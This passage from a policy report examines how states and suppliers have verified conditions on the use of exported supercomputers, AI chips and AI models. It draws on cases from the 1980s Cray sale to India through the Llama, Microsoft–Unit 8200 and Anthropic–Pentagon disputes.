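Estimates of when chips could support these checks vary widely. Ansari sorts 20 hardware methods by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as secure counters on the chip, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop these methods, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread enough for inspectors to rely on. If the work began in January 2027, inspectors could start relying on the chips between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

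Equipment added to existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether rival states could ever rely on hardware checks. The most optimistic expected the hardware to be in large-scale production within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought reliable checks were impossible.

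Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites. Even so, they expect that with five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on data-centre computation, which states cannot do today. They expect only a modest improvement in verifying rules on AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies will not let rivals examine them. They think states can already verify agreements to share AI chips about as well as states verified earlier agreements on sensitive technology, if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse.

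Some methods need no new technology. Governments can protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence services, as they have done for other weapons. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find a covert project. A large data centre is harder to keep secret than a project with a few researchers and eight chips, because it needs builders, suppliers and operators, any of whom might talk.

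## Conditions of use on exported computers, chips and AI models

American companies were selling computers with conditions on their use by the mid-1980s, long before anyone proposed trusted data centres or chips whose location can be verified. To enforce the conditions, suppliers relied mainly on machine-room staff, managers who kept logs, and officials who visited afterwards to check. Government auditors later examined how well this worked. AI developers have since set conditions on the use of their models, and in three cases this ended in public disputes.

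### The weather computer sold to India

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the only countries that made supercomputers, agreed on a plan to control their export to other countries. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, Johnston (1998) judges that such controls were effective until the mid- to late 1980s. The machines were few and bulky, and buyers needed the maker's help for years to keep them running.

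India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It could also help design nuclear weapons or missiles, so the United States at first wanted Americans to operate it and to make surprise inspections. India said this would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986, after a year of deadlock, Washington had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, which probably weakened the American negotiating position.

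India and the United States signed the agreement in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India had asked for a Cray with two processors and settled for one with a single processor. The United States therefore limited the machine's computing power as well as its use. India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dedicated the computer in March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research.

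In 1992, Indian aeronautical engineers asked to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were refused under that rule. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, attributes the story to Cray officials, who had another machine to sell and cited the refusal as proof that their safeguards worked. But the officials were citing the Indian press, which had published the story as a complaint about "American highhandedness", so it is unlikely to have been invented to reassure Washington. Few other cases show a condition on a computer preventing a forbidden use.

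The refusal probably inconvenienced aircraft and missile designers more than it held back an Indian bomb. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1998) cites an Energy Department study which found that personal computers were adequate for designing the simple weapons a new nuclear state could build. Faster machines helped most when designers also had good test data. According to the study, India could make better use of them after its nuclear tests of May 1998.

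### The sale that fell through

Cray built a second, $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies then spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use in weapons work, and India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then, Indian engineers had linked up to 256 small, readily available computers into their own supercomputer, the Param, and no foreign government could impose conditions on its use.

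Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington group opposed to such exports, told Auerbach that this vindicated the American policy, since India had been forced to develop its own machine. Cray's representative said the government had created a competitor. How much India lost depends on how good the Param was. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, but such figures describe what the processors could do in theory. A former Param engineer, by then working for Cray's new owner, told Martin and Raghuram that the Param gave inexact results on the weather centre's programs. The head of the Param project disputed this. India's main nuclear research centre had also built parallel computers, but in 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray because its own would need modification for some high-speed work.

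The failed sale seems to have left India with a less convenient computer, somewhat later, and the United States with no say over how it was used. Supporters of blocking such sales value the delay, and some told Johnston that the delay postponed Indian weapons work. He gives no evidence of how long any postponement lasted.

### What the safeguards plans required

By 2006 the Commerce Department had a standard plan for exporting powerful computers to countries it worried about, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The plan included purpose limits, under which the buyer promised not to use the computer to design nuclear explosives or the missiles that carry weapons of mass destruction, among other things. It also included activity limits, under which the buyer could not move the computer, upgrade it or open it to remote users without American permission.

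The buyer's own security staff would issue passwords, inspect programs where necessary, and keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials could visit at short notice and go through the programs, the logs and the list of users. Many commercial buyers only had to certify that they would comply.

The plan restricted loading one's own program, which it called computational access, much more tightly than exchanging data with an already approved program, such as a banking system. Structured access to an AI model rests on a similar distinction. American rules still required a safeguards plan for some computer exports in August 2026, according to the copy at CustomsMobile.

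### What officials checked

GAO found in 1998 that officials who visited buyers established only that the computer was where it should be, though in theory an inspection could have established a good deal about how the buyer used it. Energy Department experts said that buyers could easily conceal how they used a computer and that the visiting officials were not trained to detect it. Reviewing the computer's data could reveal its use, but would be costly and intrusive and would require specialists.

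Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's job. An exporter that reports a customer's misuse loses that customer, so it has little incentive to look hard for it.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a later audit, covered a wider range of goods with both civil and military uses. It counted 7,680 licences for countries of concern over three years. Officials attached conditions to 99 per cent of them and visited the buyers in 428 cases, or about 6 per cent. When GAO asked companies about those visits, 36 per cent said nobody had raised the conditions or tried to verify compliance. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the conditions, because exporters did not have to pass them on in writing.

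If those companies were typical, a visiting official would have raised the conditions for about 3.6 per cent of licences (5.6 per cent multiplied by 0.64). This is only a rough estimate, because the sample is small and officials concentrated on sensitive goods. Three-quarters of the officials who made such visits also said they lacked training in key technologies. These failures reflected a lack of effort as much as a flawed method, and some were easy to correct. GAO records that Commerce later changed its procedures so that a visit counted as successful only if the agent could check the conditions.

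Closer monitoring did happen in at least one case. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned weather computers in China, told The Next Platform that the American export licence required a US citizen to check the logs. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application and sent a report to Washington. He said he had to go through everything because nobody was going to name a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe", and that he never saw anything suspicious.

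His account is uncorroborated, and the article gets some details wrong (it dates a 21-teraflop machine to 1994, when no computer had reached one teraflop). The account is still plausible, because a weather centre runs much the same programs every day and a strange job would stand out. The same check would be harder at a university or a cloud company whose users run thousands of unrelated programs.

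### How breaches came to light

In the mid-1990s the United States dropped licences for many computer exports and left sellers to judge whether a buyer was civilian. The government refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell supercomputers to Russia's atomic energy ministry. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that he had bought some anyway from Silicon Graphics for a nuclear weapons laboratory.

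The head of Silicon Graphics said the buyer had described the work as environmental science. But according to Johnston, the laboratory's website and a Commerce Department directory both mentioned nuclear explosives, so identifying the customer did not require an on-site inspection. Milhollin told Congress that the sale would probably have stayed unknown if the minister had not bragged about it.

In a Chinese case that year, investigators found a 14-processor Sun server at an institute in Changsha that did military research. Sun had shipped it to a company in Hong Kong. The Commerce official in charge of export controls said his department's safeguards had detected the diversion, but the Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* says officials looked only because congressional committees had asked them to. The American secretary of state complained to China's foreign minister,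 and China reportedly planned to return the computer. Sun later paid $291,000 to settle the case and another involving Egypt, according to China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale*.

GAO's 1999 review *Export Controls* reports that Commerce had completed 104 routine visits to computers exported in the 1998 financial year, all with favourable results. In another visit, not yet complete, Commerce found signs that two computers had gone to a military user. Such visits could detect a computer in the wrong place, but not weapons calculations run on a computer that was where it should be.

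China did not allow such visits until June 1998, and then only on its own terms, which Johnson (2000) lists in *Export Controls*. American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any check, and Americans could attend only by invitation. No check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer that wanted to misuse a machine could wait six months. By September 1999 Commerce had completed only about 27 per cent of the visits that American law required for computers exported in the 1998 financial year, and two-thirds of the computers it had not visited were in China.

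Some computers became exempt from conditions on their use when the rules changed. *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, published by the Wisconsin Project, which Milhollin ran, describes a Cray that had failed an American review because no outsider could enter the secret Israeli site it was meant for. The government later raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer, so the machine no longer needed a safeguards plan and the sale could go ahead. Buyers could also get around a speed limit themselves. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer* describes a Defense Department warning that a buyer could order a computer just under the limit and add processors later without telling anyone. It also found that the United States had conducted only one end-use check on high-performance computers in China.

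### Conditions on AI chips for China

The January 2026 American rule that opened the way for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before export. It caps sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, and the seller must certify that American buyers have enough chips. Chinese buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

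Officials can enforce most of these conditions before shipment, while they still hold the licence and Nvidia still holds the chips. They can't enforce the ban on military use this way, because a breach would happen in China and might not involve moving the chips from the location given in the licence. Licensing officials accepted a promise of no military use even from Alibaba and Tencent, despite the Pentagon's listing of both. Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived, so the conditions have barely been tested.

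American inspectors still need Beijing's cooperation to visit Chinese buyers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a government prevented a visit for 60 days, the department would put the buyer on a list of companies it could not verify. After another 60 days, it could cut the buyer off from most American technology. Chinese officials then allowed some overdue checks, and in December the department took about two dozen Chinese companies off the list. The threat to future supplies achieved more than the 1998 arrangement had. The threat works less well on a buyer that has given up on American supplies or can get them from a smuggler.

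Inspectors are also scarce. In 2025 the United States reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes several suspected smuggling routes. One officer could count racks in a few data centres but would have little time to investigate what the centres' customers were doing.

An American supplier cannot recall a chip after delivery. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask about possible back doors in its H20 chip, the company replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. That answer helped Nvidia keep a customer, but it also meant that the company's only remaining leverage was over later deliveries, repairs and software.

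### American operators in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the United States has come closer to the arrangement India refused in 1986, in which Americans would have run the machines. Under a plan reported in May 2025, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. An American company that operates a data centre can see who its customers are and close their accounts, which it could not do if it only exported the chips to a foreign owner.

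In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. It said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the full terms. Because the foreign companies themselves would own the chips, the United States would rely more on their reports.

Data-centre companies can also apply to become a "validated end user", which spares them from seeking a licence for every shipment. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the American rules as of August 2026, an applicant needs a good record, or at least a credible plan, on physical, cyber and personnel security, compliance with export law and respect for human rights. The American government therefore does much of its checking before it grants approval, when the applicant has most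 reason to cooperate.

The Gulf states have accepted closer American involvement than India did, probably because they had no comparable alternative source for the newest chips. The arrangements are too recent to show whether the Gulf states would still accept this involvement once the data centres were full.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence. The terms for Llama 2, released in 2023, forbade military use, warfare and espionage. Anyone could download the model, and Meta did not see what people did with their copies.

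On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had adapted a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Reuters found the breach only because the researchers had published their work.

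Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Under the licence, Meta could end the researchers' right to use Llama, and they would then have to delete their copies. But Meta could not make them do so or check whether they had. Better detection would not have helped, because Meta already knew the names of the people involved.

The Chinese army may not have gained much. The researchers had adapted the model with only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, very few for model training, and Meta called the model outdated. China also had capable models of its own. The case is stronger evidence that the condition was weak than that breaking it did harm. Three days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so whether military use was allowed now depended on which country's military it was for.

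### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's terms for its cloud service, Azure, prohibit customers from using it for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls in Azure data centres in Europe.

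A few months before the Guardian's report, Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered a second review with an outside law firm. The reviewers did not read the unit's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to read their files. They used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, contracts and staff emails, which supported parts of the report. On 25 September the company said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

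Microsoft therefore had the machines, the records and the power to cut off a customer, but it still learned of the problem from journalists. This was partly because it had promised its customers privacy, and most of them would want it to keep that promise. But the records it eventually used had been available all along. Protests by its own employees also gave it a reason to look again, which it did not have when the first review ended.

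The cut-off took effect within weeks of the report, far faster than a government could usually agree on sanctions, but too late to give Microsoft control of the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance, only withdraw its own service from it. It continued to supply Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

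### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over what the conditions of use should be, although no breach had been proven. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the department was using the company's model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

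In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Officials said that existing law and policy already dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a contractor should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law did not yet account for what AI could work out about people from data the government can legally buy.

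Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused to give way. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. It accepted the lawful-use standard and said its terms still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

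The lawsuit also revealed how little Anthropic could have done to enforce its conditions of use. The department argued that the company might disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive answered in a sworn statement that the company could not see what military users typed, and could not alter or switch off the model on their networks. He had a motive to stress this, since it was the company's defence against the charge of being a risk. But one would also expect a classified network to block this kind of access by outsiders.

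The department had thus moved a hosted model to a place where Anthropic could monitor its use and revoke access about as little as Meta could with Llama. Anthropic could still refuse to provide newer models, and the six-month allowance suggests that this mattered to the department. But the department could threaten more in return, because it could also try to shut Anthropic out of other contracts.

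### Finding a breach and being able to respond

| Case | How others learned of it | What the supplier could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather computer in India | Indian engineers complained that they had been refused | Refuse access at the machine | None apparent on that occasion |
| Silicon Graphics computers in Russia | The Russian minister announced it | Refuse later sales | Detection, then leverage |
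| Sun server in China | Officials looked after Congress asked | Complain to Beijing and punish the exporter | Detection |
| Llama | Reuters read the researchers' paper | End the licence on paper | Leverage |
| Microsoft | Journalists reported it | Disable its own services | Detection |
| Anthropic | The two sides disagreed openly over terms | Withhold newer models | Leverage |

Better inspection would have helped in the Sun and Microsoft cases, where the supplier could respond but started late. It would have changed little for Llama, because detecting a violation makes a licence that nobody can enforce only slightly more useful. Where the customer is the supplier's own government, as with Anthropic, the supplier may know exactly what the customer wants to do and still be unable to prevent it.

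A supplier's leverage over how its technology is used depends less on whether the technology is hardware or software than on what the recipient still needs from the supplier. Buyers of the first Cray supercomputers needed the maker's engineers, which gave the supplier leverage over them. Suppliers have little such leverage over buyers of AI chips and none over recipients of released model weights. The host of a service keeps this leverage and can also see what its customers are doing, unless it has promised not to look or has put the service on a network it cannot access.

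As with the nuclear promises, the known breaches are weak evidence of how often buyers cheated. The audits suggest that for many years the American government did not know how often this happened.

The three AI cases are even weaker evidence about agreements between states. A company cannot offer a customer military protection or threaten it with sanctions, as the United States did with Taiwan and South Korea over plutonium, and a government may be able to punish a company that insists on its terms. Two states of similar strength would be in a different position. But Microsoft could examine its own records without permission and act on what it found without consulting allies, while a state that had delivered chips to a rival would first have to negotiate the right to check how they were being used.
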